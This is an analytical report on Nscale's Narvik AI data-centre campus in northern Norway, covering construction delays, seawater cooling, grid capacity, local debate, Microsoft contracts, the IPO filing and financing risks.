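|---|---|---|
| 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026 | July 2025 | Missed; probably none running |
| First GB300s for Microsoft in 2026 | September 2025 | No sign of a delivery |
| HENT's 25 MW building finished in 2026 | December 2025 | No sign that it is finished; Sentia's September notice has no separate date for it |
| More than 30,000 Rubin GPUs in 2027 | April 2026 | Not yet due |

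The target of 100,000 was Nscale's as well as OpenAI's, and the change of customer does not explain why Nscale missed it. Microsoft signed for about half of the campus in September 2025, and that half isn't running either.

### Nordkraft helps to run the site

On 6 July 2026 Nscale announced Nordscale Operations, which it owns 51/49 with the local power group Nordkraft. Nordkraft had already been providing services on the site during construction. Nordscale will keep the data centre's power and cooling systems working, and will hire other firms for cleaning, catering, transport and snow removal. Nscale wrote that Nordscale would begin operations in 2026, which probably means hiring and preparing the buildings, because there were no GPUs to look after.

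The arrangement gives Nscale, which had little experience of running large sites, a partner that operates power plants and a grid with about 52,000 customers. Nordkraft gets a business that does not depend on the price of electricity. Its chief executive, Eirik Frantzen, sees the venture as a first example of how to build industry "in the wake of the AI wave".

Narvik municipality also has a financial interest in the project. It owns 35.6% of Nordkraft, according to Nordkraft (2025), and so indirectly about 17% of Nordscale. It also decides on zoning for the site and its cooling pipes. Public ownership of power companies is common in Norway and the sums here are probably small, but residents who object to the pipes will be appealing to a part-owner of the company that benefits from them.

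### Cooling with water from the fjord

Nscale wants to cool the data centre with seawater from Herjangsfjorden, the fjord at Bjerkvik. The seawater would never reach the servers. Norconsult describes three separate circuits that pass heat to one another through heat exchangers, devices in which two streams of water flow past each other without mixing:

1. One circuit collects heat inside the data centre.
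2. A closed loop of fresh or treated water carries the heat down to the shore in buried pipes.
3. Pumps at the shore draw in cold seawater, which takes up the heat and flows back into the fjord somewhat warmer.

The plan is to lay two or three pipes, each 1.2 to 1.4 metres across, in a trench dug and refilled in stages. Part of the route is based on earlier plans for an ammonia pipeline between Kvandal and Lallasletta, the industrial area by the fjord. The pumping station would go either there or by the small-boat harbour in Bjerkvik, where an early sketch also includes a heated saltwater pool.

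The pipes look large enough for the whole campus. In Norconsult's illustration, water reaches the data centre at 12°C and leaves at 40°C. To carry away 200 MW of heat at that difference, the loop needs about 1.7 cubic metres of water a second, which a single pipe of the planned size could deliver at 1.1 to 1.5 metres a second. The fjord side is harder, because Norconsult wants to warm the seawater it releases as little as possible, and a smaller temperature rise means pumping more water. For 200 MW, a rise of 10°C takes about 5 cubic metres a second and a rise of 5°C takes about 10.

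Nscale believes seawater cooling could cut electricity use considerably (Seglsten, 2026, *Nscale vil kjøle ned datasenteret i Narvik med sjøvann*). It would also gain commercially, because it could run more GPUs on the same grid capacity. About 53 of the 230 MW go to cooling and other overheads. If seawater cooling halved that, to take an illustrative figure, Nscale could power nearly 9,000 more Rubin GPUs.

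In June local politicians agreed to let the planning go ahead on two conditions. Digi.no's *Ja til sjøvannskjøling av datasenter i Bjerkvik* reports that Nscale has to document how the warmer water will affect life in the fjord, and has to replace Eventyrskogen, a wood where children play, if the work damages it. Norconsult has concluded that the plan needs an impact assessment covering nature on land, in fresh water and in the sea, as well as outdoor recreation.

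Digi.no wrote that the seawater system must be in place before production starts in 2027, but that doesn't fit the schedule. Norconsult expects the municipality to adopt the zoning plan in the summer of 2027 at the earliest, and the pipes have to be laid after that. Nscale has already installed cooling equipment on the buildings, so the GPUs can presumably start without seawater and switch to it later.

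### The missing heat analysis

Norwegian law requires anyone building a data centre of more than 2 MW to analyse how others could use its surplus heat, and to have the analysis approved before construction starts. Nscale began building at Kvandal without submitting this analysis. The energy regulator, NVE, pointed this out in the summer of 2026 and issued a formal order on 29 September. Teknisk Ukeblad's *NVE gir Nscale varsel om tvangsmulkt* (2026) quotes Inga Nordberg, a director at NVE, calling the omission serious and a breach of the Energy Act. NVE gave Nscale until 15 November and warned of a coercive fine to force it to comply. It is unclear whether Nscale met the deadline.

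The fine may not matter much to a project of this size. But the analysis is required early so that a developer can still change the design, and by July two or three buildings already had cooling equipment. The seawater plan leaves room for heat customers later, but Nscale has made it more likely that any heat reuse will be added to a finished plant.

### How much electricity the campus will use

At full load all year, the 230 MW campus would use 2.0 terawatt-hours (TWh), about 1.3% of the around 160 TWh Norway generates annually. Real consumption should be lower. Viseth takes a figure of 6.9 gigawatt-hours a year per megawatt from Nscale's own applications in Narvik. That figure implies an average load of 79% and about 1.6 TWh a year, or 1% of national production.

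The national share understates the effect in the north. Norway has several electricity price areas, and the surplus that keeps prices low in the northern one is much smaller than national production. How much of that surplus the data centre uses will depend on the weather, since hydropower output follows rain and snow. For illustration, the campus at full load would use a quarter of an 8 TWh surplus, or half of a 4 TWh surplus in a dry year.

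Nordkraft's output is a firmer comparison. The plants the group runs generate 2.6 TWh a year, almost half of it from plants it owns in the region, according to Nscale's announcement of their venture. At full load, the campus would use more than one and a half times the output of those regional plants.

Epoch AI puts the price of electricity at 4 to 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with up to 10 cents elsewhere in Europe. At full load, the yearly bill would be $80 to $100 million. Electricity for each GB300 would cost $800 to $1,000 a year, compared with $600 at an illustrative 3 cents. That expense takes a noticeable part of Nscale's thin margin on the first Microsoft contract.

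### The grid queue and Hemnes

A large new electricity user needs to reserve grid capacity as well as buy power. It applies to the local grid company, which checks with Statnett whether the main lines can carry the extra load. If they can't, the applicant waits until Statnett strengthens the grid or someone ahead in the queue gives up a place.

Kvandal largely avoided this problem because Nordkraft had reserved capacity years earlier. In December 2025 the joint venture had been allotted only 130 of the 230 MW, but Teknisk Ukeblad reported in September 2026 that the data centre had been allotted all of it. So the other 100 MW, which the second Microsoft contract appears to need, now seems to be allotted too.

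Nscale's next sites have no such head start. Its largest plan is for Hemnes, a municipality farther south in Nordland county. High North News' *Aker Nscale Planning Another AI Data Center in Northern Norway* reported in October 2025 that a data centre in Korgen, a small town there, could be as large as the one at Narvik. By June 2026 the plan had grown to as much as 1 gigawatt, more than four times the size of Kvandal. Valle writes that the queue is already full, so others must drop out before Nscale can get that much power. The company hopes to start building the first 250 MW in 2027. Nscale has also asked for 140 MW at Ballangsleira, in Narvik municipality, according to Fenstad.

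Nscale has applied for a total of 1,800 MW in Norway, all in Nordland. Viseth calculates that this would use 12.4 TWh a year, nearly 9% of the country's consumption, but adds that Nscale will obviously not get everything. Companies have an incentive to ask for more than they need when grid capacity is scarce, so applications don't reliably predict what they will build. Google has applied for 1,440 MW and the Norwegian company Bulk Infrastructure for 1,120 MW. Together, the three companies have applied for 4,360 MW, about a sixth of Norway's highest recorded electricity demand.

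### The Norwegian debate

Supporters in the north want the region's power to create jobs there, which was Nordkraft's reason for preparing the land. Nordkraft already paid its owners an extra dividend when it sold its remaining stake in the company that owns the Kvandal land, and Narvik municipality was due about a third of it.

HENT's parent company expects its contracts to bring work and knowledge to firms around Narvik, though it has an interest in saying so. Aker Nscale's agreement with UiT is the largest the university has made with a private company, according to Eidum. The permanent jobs are harder to assess because Nscale and Nordkraft have said what kinds of people Nordscale will hire but not how many. Data centres need many workers during construction and far fewer afterwards.

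Tax income may also be lower than expected. Norwegian municipalities can charge up to 0.7% a year in property tax on commercial buildings, but production equipment such as servers is exempt. A building valued at 10 billion kroner would bring in at most 70 million kroner a year, and the GPUs inside, which may be worth more, would add nothing. Tax on profits goes to the state, and a company with large interest payments and equipment that loses value quickly may report little profit for years. Viseth notes that Nscale's holding company is in the Netherlands, where it can receive dividends from subsidiaries tax-free. The Norwegian subsidiaries still owe Norwegian tax on their profits.

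The objection about prices is sound in principle, because a large new customer uses up part of the surplus that keeps northern prices low. Households and existing industry would pay more, but power producers such as Nordkraft, which complained in 2025 about extremely low prices, would earn more. Narvik municipality is an owner of Nordkraft, so it could gain from higher prices even as its residents pay them. The size of the rise is unknown. One campus may have a modest effect in a wet year, but a gigawatt at Hemnes would use another 6.9 TWh in the same price area.

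Other critics question who gets the grid capacity. Viseth writes that municipalities would ideally get as many jobs as possible per megawatt, and data centres do badly by that measure. The usual reply is that a refusal would only move the data centre elsewhere. A politician in Hamar, in southern Norway, defended voting for a TikTok data centre by saying it might otherwise have gone to nearby Raufoss and used up the grid capacity anyway. Stian Jenssen, who heads Nscale in Scandinavia, makes the same argument about Hemnes, saying that if Norway does not use the capacity, the economic benefits may end up across the border in Sweden.

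The reply is convincing for Kvandal, where no other industry had connected by 2025. It is much weaker for Hemnes, because other applicants are already waiting for the same capacity. Some of them may also be data centres, but if a factory with more employees is next in line, Nscale's gigawatt would displace it.

Opposition is still mostly local and resembles earlier protests against wind farms. Some of the same people are involved because they fear that data centres' demand for power will force Norway to build more turbines. The left-wing party Rødt has also taken up the cause. Gaute Eie, investment director at Eika Kapitalforvaltning, told Osgjerd and Strøm that the data centre boom looks very much like the dot-com bubble of 2000. If Eie is right, Narvik could be left with half-used buildings and a grid reservation that other industry might have wanted. Other investors quoted by NRK think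 data centres can become an important Norwegian industry if the projects start running soon.

The government has so far sided with the supporters. Viseth describes its attitude as fairly accommodating, and the digitalisation minister laid the foundation stone at Kvandal. The state also lends to the project through Eksfin, while NVE enforces the rules on surplus heat and Statnett controls access to the main grid. Of these bodies, Statnett has the most influence over what Nscale builds next, because the company can't use its land at Hemnes without a grid reservation.

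## September to November 2026: Nscale's share filing and Microsoft's withdrawals elsewhere

Nscale (2026) announced on 18 September that it had filed a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A company must file one before it sells shares to the public in the United States, and investors can sue over false statements in it, so it is better evidence than a press release. Nscale hopes to list on the New York Stock Exchange. It left the price and number of shares blank for now but described the terms of its largest customer contracts, according to Rijo.

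### What Microsoft has to pay for

When Aker and Nscale announced the two Narvik contracts, neither said whether Microsoft must pay for GPUs it leaves idle, but it probably must. In the filing, Nscale put its active and contracted business at $103.4 billion on 31 August 2026, under long-term take-or-pay agreements, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Passed on Nscale's Texas AI Expansion Option, Reuters Reports*. The Narvik contracts should be part of that total.

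Nscale signed its statements of work with Microsoft, the documents that set out particular orders, between September 2025 and April 2026. They provide for payments of up to $43.8 billion through December 2033, not counting optional extensions. The payments depend on delivery and on the service being available, so Nscale isn't paid if a building is late or the GPUs keep failing.

EconoTimes reported in October that Nscale's customer contracts also set delivery milestones and penalties for delays. Anthropic can terminate part of its agreement if Nscale misses a stated deadline. Microsoft may have a similar right at Narvik, but coverage of the filing describes Microsoft's contracts as a group and doesn't give deadlines, penalties or termination rights for individual sites.

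The total allows a rough estimate of the second Narvik contract's value. Bloomberg's anonymous sources put Microsoft's 2025 orders at four sites at about $23 billion, which leaves $20.8 billion for later ones. By May 2026 Nscale had announced two of those, for 30,000 Rubin GPUs at Narvik and 66,000 more at Sines in Portugal. If they account for the whole $20.8 billion, Microsoft is paying about $217,000 per Rubin GPU, or about $6.5 billion for the 30,000 at Narvik.

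| Microsoft order | GPUs | Approximate value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narvik, September 2025 | 52,000 GB300 | $6.2 billion | Announced by Aker |
| Texas, Loughton and Sines, 2025 | 139,600 GB300 | $16.8 billion | Bloomberg's $23 billion minus Narvik |
| Narvik, April 2026 | 30,000 Rubin | $6.5 billion | Share of the remainder |
| Sines, May 2026 | 66,000 Rubin | $14.3 billion | Share of the remainder |

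Estimating the value of the second Narvik order from Anthropic's contract in West Virginia also gives $6.5 billion. The two estimates may agree partly by chance. The $23 billion is not an official figure, and the split changes if Microsoft has exchanged some of its GB300s for Rubins. But $6.5 billion is more plausible than the $3.6 billion that the GB300 price would give. At $6.5 billion, the two Narvik contracts would together be worth about $12.7 billion, or 29% of what Microsoft may pay Nscale.

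Payments ending in December 2033 would fit a six-year term for GPUs delivered at the end of 2027, or a five-year term for GPUs delivered at the end of 2028.

### Contract value and revenue

Since September 2025, Nscale's total contract value has included $6.2 billion for Microsoft's first Narvik order, but the order has probably not brought in any revenue yet. With all 52,000 GPUs running, it would bring in about $103 million a month. If Nscale never finished the buildings, the $6.2 billion would be removed from the total without having produced any revenue.

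| | End of 2025 | 31 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Active and contracted value | $38.0 billion | $103.4 billion |
| Of which active | $0.5 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Active share | 1.3% | 2.5% |

Nscale's active business grew fivefold in eight months, though from a very low base. About 25,000 of the 461,000 GPUs under contract were running by the end of August. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing*, noted in early September that Nscale's stated contract total had doubled within four weeks. Most of the recent growth came from one contract, which Anthropic signed on 25 August for up to $44.6 billion.

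Nscale's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $140.6 million, up from $10.4 million a year earlier, and its net loss was $1.02 billion. It spent $189.6 million on providing its services, before depreciation, or $1.35 per dollar of revenue, up from 75 cents a year earlier. A neocloud that takes on sites and staff before its GPUs run will have high costs relative to revenue for a while, and the ratio should improve as more GPUs start up. It may not improve enough, because on the July 2025 cost estimate, even a fully running GB300 order at Narvik leaves Nscale a very thin margin.

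### Dependence on Microsoft, Anthropic and Nvidia

Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85% of Nscale's contract value, in nearly equal parts. Without the Anthropic agreement, Microsoft would account for three quarters. Its share of Nscale's actual sales in 2025 was similar, at 73%, according to 金融界's *1034亿美元合同，微软(MSFT.US)和Anthropic合计占85%* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese financial site. The neocloud CoreWeave got about 67% of its 2025 revenue from Microsoft, according to the same article, so Nscale's dependence is normal for the industry, but that doesn't make it less risky.

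Nscale's largest customer, which it did not name, brought in 52% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $73 million. Microsoft is the obvious guess, and the amount fits Microsoft's first order at Sines, for 12,600 GPUs from early 2026. At about $24,000 per GPU a year, that order would bring in $75 million in three months. If the guess is right, Nscale has already delivered one small order to Microsoft.

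Nscale would lose 42% of its contracts if Microsoft left, so it has a strong reason to put Microsoft's GPUs at Narvik ahead of other work. But this dependence also lets Microsoft bargain hard if Nscale is late, and Microsoft might ask for a lower price or newer chips in return for staying.

Nvidia is Nscale's only supplier of GPUs, owns more than 5% of its shares and has agreed to guarantee up to $860 million of its obligations under a lease in Ward County, Texas, according to 金融界. Nvidia also agreed to put $1 billion into a convertible financing, a loan that investors can exchange for shares. It would therefore lose money if Nscale failed, and may be inclined to help. Nscale warned in the filing that the relationship does not remove the risk of late chips. That risk applies to the 30,000 Rubins for Narvik.

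### Microsoft leaves Loughton

Nscale's data centre in Loughton, Essex, was to supply Microsoft with 23,000 GB300s from the first quarter of 2027. On 18 October 2026, *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale's UK data centre before IPO* (Dina, 2026) relayed a Telegraph report that Microsoft had pulled out. Microsoft confirmed the withdrawal the next day, according to *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (AFP, 2026).

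EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reports that grid connection delays had pushed the expected power supply into the 2030s, a delay of at least about three years. By then a GB300 would be several years old and Microsoft could have rented the same hardware elsewhere much sooner, so few customers would have stayed. It is unclear from the reports whether Microsoft used a right to terminate or negotiated an exit, which would be useful to know when assessing the Narvik contract.

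Wheatley (2026), in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*, connected the exit with the planned share sale. Aker's chief executive, Øyvind Eriksen, played down the loss of a Microsoft contract in Tech.eu's *Microsoft "minor contract" loss, says Nscale key investor* (2026). That article appeared on 4 November, the day before the news about Texas, so he must have been talking about Loughton. Aker owns more than a fifth of Nscale and has an interest in reassuring investors, but the arithmetic supports him. At about $120,000 per GPU, the Loughton order was worth $2.8 billion, or 6% of Microsoft's total. An investor might still worry, because Nscale had announced a delivery date for a site that turned out to be years from having power.

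### The Texas option

On 5 November the Financial Times reported that Microsoft had rejected an option to more than double its contract for computing at Nscale's Texas site. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*Microsoft rejects multibillion-dollar AI deal with UK’s Nscale, FT reports*, 2026). Its own source later said that the existing Texas agreement would continue and that Microsoft had rejected the option months before Nscale's September filing. Neither the Financial Times nor Reuters named its sources.

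The size of the option is uncertain because Nscale has withdrawn its statement that the option covered another 700 MW. The corrected announcement gives 700 MW as the most the whole campus could reach, which would make the extra capacity 460 MW. Either amount would more than double the site's capacity. The correction could also mean that Microsoft never had an option in the strict sense, only an understanding that it might take more. If so, "rejected an option" is too strong, though either way Microsoft is not taking the extra capacity.

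At Loughton, Microsoft gave up GPUs that it had ordered, and Nscale lost the expected rent. In Texas, Microsoft kept its 104,000 GPUs and only declined an option to add more. This did not reduce Nscale's $43.8 billion contract total, which excludes optional extensions. Nscale did lose possible income, which the Financial Times thought might have been worth tens of billions of dollars. According to the Reuters source, Nscale is discussing the capacity with several other large customers.

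Microsoft decided against the extra Texas capacity, which was planned for late 2027, even though it was telling investors throughout this period that it was short of computing. It may have found better terms elsewhere, or wanted to limit its exposure to one small supplier. The largest deal the two companies have discussed, for 1.35 gigawatts in West Virginia, is still a letter of intent, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO*. The first power there is due in 2028. OpenAI's letter of intent for Narvik never became a contract, so Nscale's investors have good reason not to count on the West Virginia deal.

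### The orders at Narvik and Sines

Microsoft also ordered much more than it gave up in 2026. The second Narvik order and the Sines order total 96,000 Rubin GPUs and an estimated $20.8 billion, compared with 23,000 GB300s and an estimated $2.8 billion at Loughton. The Sines order suggests that Microsoft was still willing to expand at a European site that had power and an earlier order under way, and Narvik is similar in both respects.

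However, all the additions came in the spring. Nscale announced the Sines order in May, but the last of its statements of work with Microsoft dates from April, so Microsoft had probably signed by then. From April to the filing in September, Microsoft seems to have ordered nothing more from Nscale that counts towards the $43.8 billion. Microsoft may not have changed course suddenly, since it also decided against the Texas expansion months before September, perhaps at about the time it was ordering for Narvik and Sines. If so, it seems more likely that Microsoft was choosing between sites than that it was losing confidence in Nscale.

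### Six months late at Glomfjord

Glomfjord is a separate Nscale site, also in northern Norway. EconoTimes reported that in mid-October the site was six months behind schedule because of leaks in the cooling system, local regulations and construction delays. Computer Weekly had listed a 30 MW data centre there as already running, so the delay presumably affects capacity Nscale was still adding.

EconoTimes reports that Nscale is developing the site for ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, but 金融界 found no mention of ByteDance in the filing. The claim that ByteDance is the customer therefore depends on press reports, though this hardly matters for judging the delay.

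Glomfjord reflects worse on Nscale as a builder than Loughton does, although the delay is much shorter. A developer can do little about a grid connection that comes years late, though it can avoid promising a date. Leaks and slow construction are the responsibility of the developer or the contractors it chose. Nscale had also run a data centre at Glomfjord before, and the site is small. Computer Weekly listed it at 30 MW, and Narvik's 230 MW is nearly eight times that. One late site is limited evidence, but Nscale has hardly any other record to judge, because only about 5% of its contracted GPUs are running.

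### Which of these risks apply to Narvik

The power problem behind the Loughton exit does not apply to Narvik. The site had a finished substation in 2024, and the grid company has reportedly allotted it all of its 230 MW. Microsoft's Narvik contracts would be among Nscale's safest if only power could delay a data centre.

Microsoft has already contracted for the whole 230 MW at Narvik, so it has no known option there to decline. The nearest equivalent is the further 290 MW that Aker and Nscale described as an ambition in July 2025. Nobody has committed to that capacity, and after the Texas decision it would be unwise to assume that Microsoft will.

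Lateness is the risk that clearly applies. Microsoft's first GPUs were due in 2026, and National Technology News reported in the spring that Nscale had pushed back completion of the campus from the end of 2026. If the whole first order started six months late, as at Glomfjord, Nscale would go without about $620 million of rent. It would collect that rent later if the five years begin when each batch arrives, but would lose it if the contract ends on a fixed date. Nscale would also face penalties and interest. Six months of interest on the $725 million term loan, fully drawn at an illustrative 8%, would cost $29 million. The missing rent is therefore much more serious for Nscale than the interest on the buildings, though the loans for GPUs would add more interest.

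A long delay would also make the GB300s less attractive. Microsoft agreed to their price in 2025, and by late 2027 it should be able to rent Rubin systems from several suppliers. That would give it a reason to use any termination right or ask for newer chips. A delay of a few months probably wouldn't lead it to do either while it remains short of capacity. It stayed with Loughton through several delays before it gave up.

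The cooling leaks at Glomfjord could recur at Narvik, because racks of GB300s and Rubins also need liquid cooling. The risk depends on whether Nscale uses the same design and suppliers. The Narvik project has already had trouble with regulators over the missing heat analysis, but this has not stopped the work.

Financing may be the most serious problem, especially for the second half of the campus. The loan that Nscale (2026) announced in May covers a little under half of the site, and the lenders have not committed money for the rest. According to Dobler (2026), in *Nscale braucht laut Prospekt für 2027 weitere Finanzierung*, Nscale needs further financing for 2027. The Rubin GPUs are due at Narvik that year. 金融界 reports that Nscale already owed more than $8 billion at the end of August, not counting financing from the computer maker Dell.

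Nscale's management acknowledged in the filing that there had been substantial doubt about whether the company could continue as a going concern, meaning whether it could pay its bills over roughly the next year. Its plans relied on loans and share sales that nobody had committed to. Management concluded that it could deal with this by postponing or cutting capital spending. That is reasonable for the company as a whole, but Narvik is one of the places where it could postpone spending.

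Cutting spending at Narvik would be expensive. Microsoft has signed for all of the capacity, much of the building work is under way, and Nscale would lose rent for every month of delay. The Anthropic project in West Virginia looks like the more natural candidate for cuts because it has no committed financing and is at an earlier stage, but Anthropic can terminate part of its agreement if Nscale misses a deadline. The project is also very large. *Bloomberg: Aker-selskap inngikk stor datasenterkontrakt med Anthropic*, a story from the Norwegian news agency NTB, puts it at about 460 MW. At the $50 million per megawatt that Aker and Nscale expected for Narvik's first phase, it would cost about $23 billion.

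The money Nscale has been raising is small beside that. On 25 September it announced $3.36 billion in convertible financing, of which it had received $2.36 billion, with Nvidia's $1 billion expected in mid-November. The share sale might raise another $3 billion, according to Dina. Narvik needs far less money than West Virginia and has a stronger customer, so it should be easier for lenders to support. But if investors turn against Nscale altogether, Narvik could still have to wait for funding, even though it is a good site.

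By mid-November 2026 there was no report that Microsoft had cancelled or reduced either Narvik contract.
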